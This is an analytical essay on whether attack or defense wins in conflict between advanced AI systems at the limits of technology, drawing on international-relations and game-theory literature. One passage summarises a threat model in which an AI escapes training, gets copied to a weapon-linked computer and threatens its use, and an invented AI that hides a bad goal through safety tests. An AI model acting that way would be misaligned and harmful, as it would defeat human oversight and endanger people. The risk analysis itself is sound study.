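# Attack and defense between advanced AI systems at the limits of technology

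## What does it mean for attackers or defenders to have the advantage once technology stops improving?

The offense-defense balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those the defender uses to stop the attack. Political scientists developed the concept to study war, with armies and missiles in mind. Writers on AI have since used it to think about conflict between AI systems far more capable than today's.

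In the simplest case, two AI systems each have every useful technology the laws of physics allow, so neither can invent anything useful that the other lacks. One controls a planet's worth of matter, energy and computing hardware, and the other tries to take it. Can the owner build defenses that the other system cannot break through? If not, does breaking through take more or fewer resources than building the defenses did?

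### A ratio of costs

A conflict is defense-dominant when the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is above one, and offense-dominant when it is below one. The Course Correct, a blog on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, illustrates this with imaginary countries. A country of open plains wants half the territory of a mountainous neighbor, and the invasion would cost it three times what the neighbor must spend to prevent it, so the ratio is 3:1. Against another country with a long, exposed coast, the same invader might have to spend only half as much as the defender, a ratio of 1:2.

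For AI systems, the unit could be energy instead of money. If the owner puts 100 units into fortifications and a rival needs 300 to overcome them, the ratio is 3. The ratio measures how large an advantage in resources the rival needs. It does not make the owner safe, since a rival with 400 units still wins.

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, proposes two ways to measure the balance. One is to give both sides comparable resources and ask how likely a determined aggressor is to conquer the other. The other is to fix the chance of conquest and ask how large a resource advantage the aggressor needs. Conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he calls a situation "offense dominant" when conquest is merely easier than usual. A stricter definition, that the attacker usually achieves its aim at equal spending, is more useful for a question about the limits of technology.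 His observation about conquest suggests that history offers very few cases of offense dominance in this strict sense. But he is describing the seizure and holding of territory, so this is weak evidence about attacks that only wreck or copy things.

The ratio may also change as budgets grow. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model conflicts in which rising investment by both sides helps offense at first and defense later.

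Van Evera credits the classic treatment of the subject to Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma." The security dilemma is the problem that a state arming for its own safety makes its neighbors less safe. Jervis argued that the severity of this problem depends on two variables. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage, where an offensive advantage means that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The second is whether defensive weapons and policies differ from offensive ones, so that a state can protect itself without threatening others. A fortress can't be used to invade a neighbor, but a tank division can either defend a border or cross it. Advanced AI systems might have trouble keeping defensive and offensive capabilities separate, because a machine that can throw cargo across a solar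 system can also throw projectiles across it.

Jervis also noticed that "advantage" covers two separate questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow. The answers often match, but they can differ. If shields cost much less than the weapons they stop but take a day to switch on, the defender has the advantage in spending, but whoever strikes first may still win.

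### Levy's objection

In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy argued that the idea of an offense-defense balance was too vague to be useful in a theory. Writers had used the term to mean the ease of conquering territory, the characteristics of particular weapons, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defense, and the incentive to strike first. A hypothesis that is plausible under one definition can be circular or false under another.

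Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, reply to this complaint and to a related one, that nobody could measure the balance even after defining it. They define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They assess it for a particular pair of states, whereas earlier writers often described whole eras as offensive or defensive.

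In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply this approach to drones in a conflict between China and Taiwan. They use four indicators from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, force employment (how a side uses what it has), and optimality (comparing the best available attack with the best available defense). They conclude that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defense by increasing attrition and complicating logistics, provided that Taiwan procures them cost-effectively, keeps production resilient, and adapts its doctrine.

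In The Course Correct's example of two imaginary countries, the balance depends on what the invader wants and which country attacks. The 3:1 ratio applied to an invader that wanted half of its mountainous neighbor. If the invader wants all of it, the neighbor's small population has to defend more territory, and the ratio might fall to 1:1. If the mountain country attacks instead, with a military built entirely for that purpose, the ratio might be 1:6. So one pair of rivals has at least two balances, one for each direction of attack. The blog multiplies them to get what it calls the compound balance, here 3:1 times 1:6, or 1:2, and concludes that both countries have reason to prefer attacking.

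That last step requires a further assumption about costs. Suppose that defense costs the mountain country 10 and attack costs it 1. By the two ratios, attack then costs the plains country 30 and defense costs it 6. The product is still 1:2, but the plains country pays five times as much to attack as to defend, so a single number for a pair of rivals can mislead even when everyone agrees on its definition.

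When there is a third rival, defending against one neighbor can make an attack by another less risky. In the blog's story, the plains country builds walls against one neighbor that raise the 1:6 ratio to 1:1. But the walls also remove its coastal neighbor's reason for never using a hidden stock of biological weapons, which was fear that the disease would spread back across the border.

The reply to Levy works, but it gives the balance a definite meaning only for a named pair of rivals, with a stated aim and a stated setting. "Defense wins at the limits of technology" is then a claim about a great many ratios, some of which could favor the attacker. The case of two fully advanced AI systems is simpler than most in one respect. Both sides draw on the same designs, and it is fairly natural to assume that they act optimally, though the same assumption is generous for human general staffs. The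 aim of the attack and the setting still need to be stated.

### What the attacker is after

Offense-defense theory is mostly about territory. An AI system could attack another with any of four aims, and each could have its own balance.

Taking resources comes closest to conquest. The attacker wants working mines, power plants and computers, so it can't simply bombard them, and an owner about to lose can wreck them out of spite or to carry out an earlier threat. The winner also has to hold what it has taken. Jervis pointed out that strong defenses sometimes help an aggressor do this. An army that can dig in quickly can keep the ground it seized in its first advance, which is why Britain and France found it so hard to push Germany out of France in the First World War.

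Destroying a rival usually takes fewer resources than conquering it, because nothing has to survive the attack. A nuclear-armed state may be able to ruin a country that it could never occupy. But the attacker gains only the rival's removal, and any part of the rival that survives can strike back.

Even when both sides know all technology and have no reason to steal blueprints, each still has secrets of its own: its plans, the positions of its hidden forces, its cryptographic keys, and its private records. The owner has to protect every copy of a secret for as long as it matters, while a thief needs to succeed only once. The owner may never notice the theft and has no way to take the knowledge back.

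An attacker could also try to change the rival's goals by altering its code or memory, or by feeding it inputs that shift its behavior. Wars between states offer only loose parallels, such as a bribed general or a puppet government. If the attack works, the attacker gets everything the rival owned undamaged, so the gain is large compared with the effort. Whether it can work depends less on mass and energy than on how well the rival can check its own inputs and state.

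A defender can be strong against one kind of attack and weak against another. A system spread over thousands of hidden sites is very hard to destroy. But the sites have to exchange messages to act as one system, and a thief could intercept those messages or a saboteur could forge them.

### The technology ceiling

At the technology ceiling, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls technological maturity, civilization has developed every useful capability that physics permits. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), gives a reason to expect that a civilization might get there. He suggests that as long as research and development do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The order of discovery affects when each capability arrives, but not whether it does.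 Neglected technologies get easier to develop as general understanding and instruments improve, until even a tiny effort is enough, and sometimes another technology provides the same capability.

Bostrom does not present this conjecture as certain. Some technologies might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long anyone tried, and others might be feasible but never get built. Such exceptions would matter a great deal in a conflict, because a single missing defensive technology could shift the advantage from the defender to the attacker. The conjecture also doesn't imply that two rivals would be equally advanced, since a civilization could reach the limits of technology while one system within it kept the best designs to itself.

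Bostrom suggests using what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, a method that uses established physical law and computer simulation to work out the properties of systems nobody can build yet. Bostrom grants that it won't always settle whether a given technology is feasible, but says it is arguably the best method available.

Once technology stops improving, neither a surprise invention nor a lead in research can decide a conflict. Predictions about rival AI systems usually rest on much that no longer applies at that point. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one superintelligent system or several would end up in control, builds its models around three quantities: the time an attacker takes to develop an attack, the time the defender takes to develop a defense, and how far the defender lags behind. When both sides already know every design, there is no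 research time left to compare and no lag in knowledge. Manufacturing still takes time, so a defender without a defense in place has to build one even if it knows the design.

Mistaken beliefs that offense has the advantage should also become rarer. Van Evera thinks that offense dominance is more often imagined than real. Two systems with complete technical knowledge should rarely misjudge what a weapon can do, though they could easily misjudge how many weapons the other side has.

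The world may still be dangerous once technology stops improving. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on dangerous inventions, models technological progress on the assumption that maturity is desirable and stable and that only some orders of discovery on the way there are dangerous. This assumption makes the path to maturity easier to study, but it presupposes an answer to the question of whether attack or defense has the advantage at the end. If physics allows a devastating attack and no practical defense against it, both rivals will have that attack permanently, with no later discovery to counter it.

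The two sides can still differ in other ways. Van Evera treats the balance as a sum of military technology and doctrine, geography, social structure and alliances, and only the technology stops changing at the ceiling. One system may have ten times the resources of the other, or a thousand years of fortification that the other lacks. One may be far from any rival while the other sits between two, as Germany did between France and Russia before 1914. A system can also know all of technology without knowing its opponent, just as a poker player with perfect command of strategy still can't see the other player's cards.

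How much a difference in resources matters depends on the balance between attack and defense. In Van Evera's example, the ratio of forces between two states swings from 2:1 to 1:2. If an attacker needs 3:1 to conquer, neither state can conquer the other before or after the swing. If 1.5:1 is enough, the first state goes from being able to conquer the second to being at risk of conquest by it.

### Three claims about attackers

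The claim that attackers have the advantage once technology stops improving can mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

The strongest claim of attacker advantage is that for every defense physics allows, some attack defeats it. A single defense that no attack can defeat would refute this. The claim is not very informative without a limit on the attacker's resources, because an attacker with a million times the defender's resources could probably overrun any physical target.

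A weaker claim is that an attacker who spends as much as the defender wins, meaning that the ratio of attack cost to defense cost is below one. This can be false even if every defense eventually falls. For example, attackers might be able to take any fortress, but only by spending three times what it cost to build.

The remaining claim, that an attack gains more than it uses up, also depends on how much there is to capture. If the defender owns 1,000 units of resources and spends 100 of them on defense, at a ratio of 3 the attacker spends 300 and captures the other 900. Defense has the advantage in this conflict, but the attacker still gains 600 units. More generally, if the defender owns R and spends D on defense, and the ratio is r, the attacker spends rD to capture R − D, so it gains nothing once D reaches R/(1 + r). For a defender with 1,000 units, that threshold is 250 units at a ratio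 of 3, 500 at a ratio of 1, and about 667 at a ratio of one half. The defender can therefore make an attack unprofitable even when offense has the advantage, but at a ratio of one half it has to spend two-thirds of what it owns to do so.

This arithmetic assumes that the ratio is the same at every level of spending, that the attack is certain to succeed, and that fighting destroys none of the prize. If fighting ruins half of what the attacker captures, the defender at a ratio of 3 needs only about 143 units. The calculation also assumes that the attacker wants the resources. A rival that attacks because it fears being attacked later may accept spending more than it captures, and making the prize smaller does not deter it.

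## Can an attacker free to choose its method always find one that works?

An AI system trying to destroy a rival could bombard it, corrupt its software or cut off its energy. The resources needed to attack, relative to those needed to defend, differ for each method, and the attacker chooses which one to use. A defender should therefore expect an attack by the method it is weakest against, even if it is strong against all the others.

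Eli Tyre builds a general argument on this in his essay *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Tyre wanted to know whether anyone could let rivals build AGI and rely on defense, or would have to stop them from building it.

### One weak point is enough

The argument starts from the attacker's freedom to choose any possible method of attack, while the defender has to respond to whichever one the attacker picks. If offense has the advantage with even one method, the attacker will use it, and offense will have the advantage in the whole conflict. The defender therefore always faces its worst case, however well it would do on average, which Tyre calls adverse selection.

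This reasoning doesn't depend on any particular weapon. Tyre uses nanotechnology as his example and grants that defending against it might take fewer resources than attacking with it, but a competent attacker would then use something else. Defense would have to be easier than offense for every method an attacker might choose, which he considers a "strong (and strange)" thing to believe about the world.

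otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, state much the same idea as a "single domain theorem." If offense can win in just one domain, and winning there is sufficient for a takeover, then offense breaks the entire defense. This is true almost by definition. The hard part is to show that some domain really is sufficient, and their candidates are guesses, such as an AI that synthesizes an extremely deadly pathogen.

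### Intelligence and start-up costs

Tyre thinks an avenue can also be dangerous because it rewards intelligence much more than material resources. He imagines two AI systems fighting with fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other with 150, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent system would need to make up the difference. If it needed only a few, the side with more material would win most fights, but if it needed millions, it would have almost no chance against even a slightly smarter opponent. Adverse selection applies here too, since a smarter system would look for the domain where intelligence counts most and convert its gains there into resources to use elsewhere.

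We can measure such an exchange rate in chess, because one player can start with pieces missing. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated about 1100 (roughly the level of a casual player), describes playing against Stockfish, a leading chess program. In an even game, titotal's chance of winning was perhaps one in a million. It rose to about 2% with an extra rook, about 50% with two extra bishops, and about 90% with an extra queen. An extra knight made no visible difference to titotal, but a grandmaster with the same advantage won 80% of the time against another program, Komodo.

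Judging by these numbers, a moderate material advantage can offset an enormous difference in skill. But Stockfish had no special training for playing a piece down. According to The Spectator's *Man and machine*, a program tuned to play without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14–2 in a series of fast online games. So the amount of material needed to offset a difference in skill depends heavily on whether the more skilled side has prepared for its handicap. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects human results against a similar program at handicaps as large as a queen and two rooks, though its author thinks the statistics make the program look better than it is and warns that many of the samples are small.

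Intelligence should matter less as a separate factor at the technology ceiling. If both sides know the best possible design for a mind, either can run it, and any remaining difference in intelligence comes from how much computing hardware each side has, which is a material resource. Similarly, two perfect chess players would have no skill gap, and the one who started a queen ahead would presumably always win.

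Tyre's remaining condition is that the attack costs little to develop in absolute terms, or that the attacker can develop it quietly. Nuclear weapons strongly favor offense, but they need scarce uranium and a complex industrial process, so governments have kept them to about nine countries. If anyone could make a nuclear explosion from household materials, no ban would work. His full claim is that a conflict becomes very hard to survive by defense alone when some avenue favors either offense or intelligence and is also cheap or quiet to develop.

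Start-up costs matter most when an authority is trying to restrain many possible attackers. If two rivals each own a planet, either can easily afford a weapon that costs as much as a large country's economy. But a low cost lets more parties attack, and a defender may be able to watch for a large project where it could never find a small one.

### Reasoning to the end of the arms race

Weapons and countermeasures have tended to alternate. Tyre lists naval guns followed by ironclads, submarines followed by convoys, and nuclear weapons followed by missile submarines able to retaliate. He expects machine learning, in turn, to make missile submarines easier to find.

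Tyre speculates that superintelligent rivals might skip most of this history. A chess player doesn't attack a rook if doing so loses the queen a move later, and a system that can foresee the sonar that will find its submarines may never build them. Each side would reason through the whole series of measures and countermeasures, then build only what still works at the end. That would mean the cheapest offensive weapons with no good countermeasure, plus the defenses needed to stop a rival from disabling those weapons before they were ready. He adds that the equilibrium might be totally different.

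The picture leaves open which side wins, though it is appealing for systems at the technology ceiling, where the stack stops growing. In a finite game with alternating moves, no chance and no hidden information, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw, depending on the rules and the starting position. With perfect play, tic-tac-toe is a draw and the first player wins Connect Four. In nim, where players take counters from heaps, the first player wins from heaps of 3, 4 and 5, but the second wins from heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Perfect foresight removes mistakes on both sides, which doesn't generally favor either one.

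The stack may also have no last item. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who reasons through every counter goes around in a circle.

### The advantage of choosing last

Even if every defense has some attack that beats it, there may be no single attack that beats every defense. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every choice loses to another, but no choice beats both of the others.

If one attack beats every defense, the attacker can build it without knowing anything about its target. If instead each defense has its own weakness, the attacker has to find out which defense it faces and prepare the matching attack before the defender can change anything. Tyre says the crux is whether at least one technology favors offense over all available defenses, which is the stronger claim. His conclusion would also follow from the weaker claim that each defense loses to some attack, but only if defenses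 are visible and slow to change.

*Managing asymmetric conflict* (Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues, 2005) models a contest between an incumbent, such as a government, and a challenger, such as a guerrilla force. In the model, a challenger with few resources can win by attacking in a way the incumbent did not prepare for, because the incumbent is locked in by its past investments. A defender that has covered a planet in fortifications has made a very large investment of this kind. But attackers can lock themselves in too. A fleet built to defeat one kind of shield may take years to arrive, and a defender who sees it coming can choose its defense after the attacker has committed to a method.

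Minimax reasoning, in which each side assumes that the other will respond as well as possible, defines the value of choosing last exactly. Let p(a, d) be the chance that attack a succeeds against defense d. If the attacker sees the defense before choosing, the defender should pick the d that minimizes the largest p(a, d) over all attacks. If the defender sees the attack before choosing, the attacker should pick the a that maximizes the smallest p(a, d) over all defenses. The attacker's chance of success is at least as high in the first case as in the second, and the difference is the value of choosing last.

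An attack's chance of success can range from zero to certainty depending on which side sees the other's choice first. Suppose a fortress has two gates, the defender has troops for only one, and the attacker can assault only one. The attacker always wins if it sees where the troops are, and always loses if the defender sees where the attack is going. If neither can see the other's choice, each should pick a gate at random, and the attack succeeds half the time. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that when both sides have finitely many options and may randomize, the highest success rate the attacker can guarantee equals the lowest rate to which the defender can limit it.

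That value can be anything, depending on how much the defender can cover. If a fortress has ten gates and the defender can guard nine, an attack on one gate succeeds one time in ten. If the defender can guard only one, it succeeds nine times in ten. Both sides play perfectly in each case. In Tyre's argument, the attacker can choose from everything physics allows, but so can the defender, and a well-chosen defense may cover many attacks at once. The attacker's freedom to choose is a real advantage, but we can't tell whether it is enough without knowing what resources attack and defense each require.

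### What it costs to cover every avenue

As a simple illustration, suppose that holding avenue i takes r_i units of defense for every unit of attack. The attacker has a budget A and can put all of it into any avenue. The defender has a budget D and must be ready everywhere, so it needs r_i × A on each avenue i. It can hold every avenue if the r_i add up to no more than D/A.

Suppose there are five avenues, each with r_i = 0.1, meaning that an attacker must outspend the defender ten to one on any of them. The sum is 0.5, so a defender with the same budget as the attacker can cover all five and have half its budget left over. Adding a sixth avenue with r_i = 2 raises the sum to 2.5, and the defender loses at equal budgets, as Tyre's argument predicts. Hiding its forces doesn't help, because even its whole budget is too little to hold the sixth avenue. A defender with two and a half times the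 attacker's budget could still hold all six, so one offense-dominant avenue doesn't make defense impossible for a richer party.

The same sum shows that a conflict can favor the attacker overall even if no single avenue does, a danger that Tyre doesn't discuss. For example, eleven avenues at 0.1 add up to 1.1, so a defender with a budget equal to the attacker's can't fully cover them, even though defense has a tenfold advantage on each.

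Economists have found this effect in more careful models. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) study a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. Even if the defender has an advantage on each front, its payoff falls to zero when there are many fronts, meaning that defending them takes as much effort as it is worth. Defenders sometimes surrender without a fight. Chance plays a larger part in this model than in the budget illustration, so a well-defended front can still fall. If each of ten fronts had an independent 95% chance of holding, all ten would hold only about 60% of the time.

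*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) models a conflict in which some targets can back each other up. Both sides assign forces at the same time, and whoever assigns more to a target wins it. The attacker succeeds if it knocks out any one of several networks. Some networks fail when a single target falls, while others keep working as long as one target survives. The defender's exposure is the sum of 1 for each target in a network of the first kind and 1/n for each network of the second kind, where n is the number of targets in that network.

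The defender comes out ahead only if it values survival more than the attacker values success by a factor larger than this exposure. One of their examples has three networks with two essential targets each and two networks with five interchangeable targets each. The exposure is 6 + 2/5 = 6.4, and nearly all of it comes from the six essential targets. If each of those six had a backup, the exposure would fall to 3.4.

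In every equilibrium of this model, the attacker strikes at most one network at a time. If that network has essential targets, the attacker hits one of them, chosen at random. When the exposure is too high, the defender sometimes leaves everything undefended. With ten essential targets and equal stakes, it does so 90% of the time. This supports Tyre's picture of an attacker that concentrates on one point, but the defender's design also matters a great deal, because a backup reduces exposure without requiring the defender to win at more places.

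### Are decisive avenues rare?

A reader of Tyre's essay objected that history contains few weapons with a strong offensive advantage. The reader argued that, by Tyre's reasoning, Russia should have been able to demolish Ukraine because it could choose among many avenues of attack, but it could not. Tyre says he is unsure what to make of this. He replies that aggressors usually want to conquer rather than annihilate, and that Russia's nuclear weapons would be enough if it wanted to destroy Ukraine. He also suspects a selection effect in which very one-sided conflicts end quickly or never begin, so the wars we remember are those in which neither side had an overwhelming advantage.

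The reply about aims is good, but it narrows the argument, because an attacker that wants the target intact has fewer methods to choose from. The selection effect is weaker support. It could explain why we would remember few decisive weapons even if there had been many, but it gives no reason to think there were many.

The list also depends on the target. otto.barten and Martin tentatively rate biological attack as strongly offense-dominant today, cyberattack as moderately so, and most of their other domains as unclear or dependent on context. A pathogen that could kill most of humanity would not harm a data center that runs without people. Part of the attacker's freedom in their analysis comes from ignoring the law, since a rogue AI can break into other people's computers or pay for help with stolen money, and a defensive AI with law-abiding owners can't. This difference would not exist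 between two rivals with no common legal authority.

### Winning one theater

An attacker may also succeed on one avenue and still not win the conflict. The same reader pointed to the First World War, in which German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the Atlantic. But winning that theater outright would not have been the same as winning the war. The sum in the budget illustration should therefore include only avenues that can decide the whole conflict, and an attacker may have to win on several together.

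Most attacks also consist of several steps that must all work. Barten and Martin describe an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again. Stopping any one of these steps stops the attack. For each avenue the attacker might choose, the defender can choose which step to block, and should pick the one that takes the least defense. An avenue whose steps would take 3, 1 and 0.05 units of defense to block therefore adds only 0.05 to the sum, provided the attacker has no way around the blocked step.

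This is the idea behind the "Swiss cheese" defense that Barten and Martin recommend, in which each of several imperfect layers catches what others miss. In their invented example, an AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests while hiding a bad goal, but its unusual network traffic and heavy use of computing power give it away, and people shut it down in time. A made-up story isn't evidence that the layers would work. Layers also help much less if they share a flaw, because one trick could then fool both the safety tests and the traffic monitors.

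### Defenses that cover many avenues

The budget sum counts a separate defense for each avenue, which is often too pessimistic. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, first considers a government that must protect each site separately, then lets it spend on border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect all the sites if they succeed. In military writing, *Tactics of Attack and Defense in Physical and Digital Environments* lists timing, location and method among the attacker's sources of leverage and concludes that defense in depth negates much of that leverage.

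One obvious general defense for an AI system is to spread its hardware and copies of itself over many distant places. In the earlier example, defending all six avenues required 2.5 times the attacker's budget. Suppose that dispersal costs 0.3 times the attacker's budget and cuts what the defender must spend on every avenue to a quarter. The total falls to 0.3 + 0.625 = 0.925, so the defender can now hold at equal budgets. The avenue that favored offense now requires 0.5 times the attacker's budget to defend, down from 2. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that a general defense can be enough to stop an avenue from favoring offense.

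No single defense covers every attack, because whether dispersal helps depends on the attacker's aim. Suppose a system keeps ten copies of an archive. A rival that wants to destroy the archive has to destroy all ten copies, and the exposure in Kovenock and Roberson's sense is 1/10. A rival that wants to read the archive needs only one copy, and the exposure is 10. A defender who also fears theft needs another defense, such as encryption.

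### Attacks nobody has thought of

A defender can prepare only for attacks it knows about, or for effects that many attacks have in common. Until technology levels off, a rival may discover an attack the defender doesn't know about. *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more advanced AI, argues that defenders are at a disadvantage because nobody knows what future technologies will be or how to defend against them.

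Some of the unknown technologies will be defenses, so ignorance alone doesn't show that an attacker can always find a method that works. But timing favors the attacker, which can use a new weapon as soon as it has built one, while the defender has to notice the weapon, find a counter and deploy it everywhere. If the attack is fast and decisive, a counter that is possible in principle comes too late.

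Tyre thinks new discoveries will eventually produce an attack the defender can't stop. Each generation of AI scientists opens up new technologies and "re-rolls the dice" on whether offense has the advantage. If every roll had an independent 10% chance of producing a decisive attack, the chance of avoiding one would be about 35% after ten rolls and 12% after twenty. This assumes that no discovery improves defense in general, but Tyre's own examples of ironclads and convoys show that some do. Still, if a single decisive attack is enough to end the conflict, the defender can't count on surviving long enough to find a counter.

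At the technology ceiling, no new technologies appear, so the list of useful ones is finite and known, at least if we count minor variations as one. The defender can then, in principle, add up the cost of covering every avenue of attack. Whether or not the defender can afford the total, that won't change as long as the attacker's and defender's budgets stay in the same proportion.

Knowing every technology does not quite mean knowing every attack. Chess is finite and its rules fit on a page, yet nobody has worked out perfect play. Long after the last new machine has been invented, a rival could still find a new combination of familiar machines or a better plan for using them. A system with enormous computing power would have searched far more of these combinations than any human general staff could, but so would its opponent, and the two might not have searched the same ones.

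Someone could also be wrong about having reached the limits of technology. A thousand years without a useful discovery would be good evidence that none remain, but the record would look the same if one very obscure weapon were still undiscovered. A defender that has overlooked a defense uses more resources than necessary, but one that has overlooked an attack may lose everything to a rival that found it.

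A sensible defender keeps part of its budget in reserve. In the example with five avenues at 0.1 and equal budgets, the defender has half its budget left. That would cover one unforeseen avenue with a requirement of up to 0.5, if the defender could turn the reserve into the right defense in time. An unforeseen avenue at 2 would still defeat it. General defenses such as distance and backups are worth more than their effect on known attacks suggests, because they also work against some weapons the defender has never imagined.

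## As both sides spend more, who gains?

In the budget illustration above, doubling both budgets changes nothing, because holding an avenue always takes the same amount of defense per unit of attack. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe drop that assumption in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* They find that rising budgets help the attacker first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD scaling.

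Spending is one of the few things that can still change once technology reaches its limits. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that technology can shift the balance between attack and defense by creating a new kind of conflict, by changing how well a given force fights, or by letting both sides field more of everything. At the limits of technology, rivals can keep collecting matter and energy for a very long time, so both forces can keep growing.

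### From spending to success

The analysis starts with a contest success function, E[S] = F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success given the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's, D. S, the measure of success, could be the territory captured, the number of secrets stolen, or 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

A fixed ratio between the costs of attack and defense is a special case. If $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defense, a fixed ratio implies that $6 million just beats $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a border wall to show how the ratio can change. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a defender who doubles its spending and closes the gap gets much more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany invaded through Belgium in 1940. Cost seems to have been a significant reason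 for the gap, so a war with twice the resources on both sides might have gone better for France.

The two measures of the balance generalize Van Evera's to cover any kind of attack and any degree of success. When both sides invest D, the attacker's expected success is F(D, D). Under OD scaling, F(D, D) rises and then falls as D grows.

### Holding a line

In the ground-invasion model, an attacker tries to break through a defended front with N points. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its total force D evenly, with D/N at each point. The attacker concentrates its force, but it needs B times the defender's force at a point to break through there, because advancing troops are more exposed than troops behind cover. By a traditional rule of thumb, B is 3. Neither side can usefully put a force larger than M at one point, because its units would get in each other's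 way.

If the attacker sends a_i to point i, the force that gets through there is a_i − B × min(M, D/N), or zero if that is negative. Success is the total over all points. The attacker does best by sending the maximum M to as many points as it can.

Garfinkel and Dafoe plot a case with 10 points to defend, where each unit of defense stops 2 units of attack and the attacker can send at most 1 unit to any point. With 1 unit on each side, the defender has 0.1 at each point, so the attacker loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. The amount that gets through rises to 1.2 with 2 or 3 units on each side, then falls to 0.8 with 4 and zero with 5. With 5 units, the defender has 0.5 at every point, enough to stop the 1 unit the attacker can send there.

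From then on, the attacker can't break through with any budget, even a thousand times the defender's. This result depends on M, the limit on how much force the attacker can put at one point. If the attacker could put its whole force there, then at equal budgets it would get D − 2D/10 = 0.8D through, which grows without limit as D does. So for any physical conflict at the technology ceiling, we want to know whether crowding still limits an attack.

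The model also assumes that every point is alike, that no reinforcements arrive during the battle, that the attacker must wipe out the defenders at a point to pass it, and that losses grow in proportion to the size of the opposing force. Garfinkel and Dafoe relax these assumptions in an appendix and conclude that the mechanism still works under reasonable changes. They also cite a 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, that produces the same rise and fall.

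The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate both the advantage of concentrating forces and its limits. The Allies used disinformation to make Germany spread its forces over many plausible landing sites, then attacked five beaches with superior local numbers. Even so, one of the beaches became congested. Germany could have defended every plausible site more easily if both sides had had far more troops. With far fewer on both sides, the Allies might have landed too small a force to achieve anything.

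### Finding flaws in software

The other model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Both sides search the same system, which has N flaws. The defender fixes what it finds, and the attacker keeps whatever the defender has missed. If one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the expected number of zero days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

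The attacker's expected number of zero days is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If there are 10 flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days when each side spends 1 unit of effort, 2.5 when each spends 5, and none when each spends 10.

The cost of an attack changes in the same way. The attacker must spend about 1.1 units to expect one zero day against a defender who spends 1. Against a defender who spends 5, it needs 2, so the ratio of attack cost to defense cost drops from 1.1 to 0.4. Against a defender who spends 9, it needs 10, and the ratio is back to 1.1. If the defender spends more than that, the attacker can expect less than one zero day even if it finds every flaw in the system.

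Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries of flaws are independent, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort until none are left.

*Security Technology Arms Race* (Dowd, 2021) describes a new junior employee who found no flaws in the Chrome browser for six months and then found four in two weeks. If most of the work of finding flaws is learning the program, attackers and defenders would both gain very little until they spend enough to learn it.

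The assumption of independence probably overstates the defender's difficulty. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimized search tools may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender because a flaw that both sides find is not a zero day. Two rivals at the technology ceiling could both run the best possible search program. If it always found the same flaws in the same order, an attacker with an equal budget would find nothing that the defender had missed. But an attacker would have good reason to randomize its search, or to look where the defender is least likely to.

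### Why both models give the same pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe trace the pattern to four conditions, which together are enough to produce it:

- A defender that fully covers one point of attack stops almost any attack there.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker can find a point where it has much more coverage than the defender.
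- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

At low budgets, more spending helps the attacker exploit gaps. At high budgets, the defender runs out of gaps to fill.

The second condition is the most likely to fail. They think missile attacks probably favor the attacker more and more as both sides add missiles, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in each other's way long before they formed a solid wall. Drone swarms might be different, since defensive drones can hover, coordinate closely, and each destroy several attackers in turn. They consider OD scaling for swarms plausible but far from certain.

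In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) model phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to get into an organization. They find that sending more messages can hurt the attacker's chances, because each message may fool someone but may also raise an alarm. With roughly present-day human performance, the attacker's best chance of getting in unnoticed is 28%, with 26 messages, and sending more lowers it. A larger budget therefore wouldn't help the attacker against this target, though the attacker could spend the money on others.

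### A worked example

Here is a simplified illustration of OD scaling, which is not Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula. A system has N flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. A flaw is dangerous if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't, which has probability p(1 − p). If one such flaw is enough for a breach, the chance of a breach is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^N.

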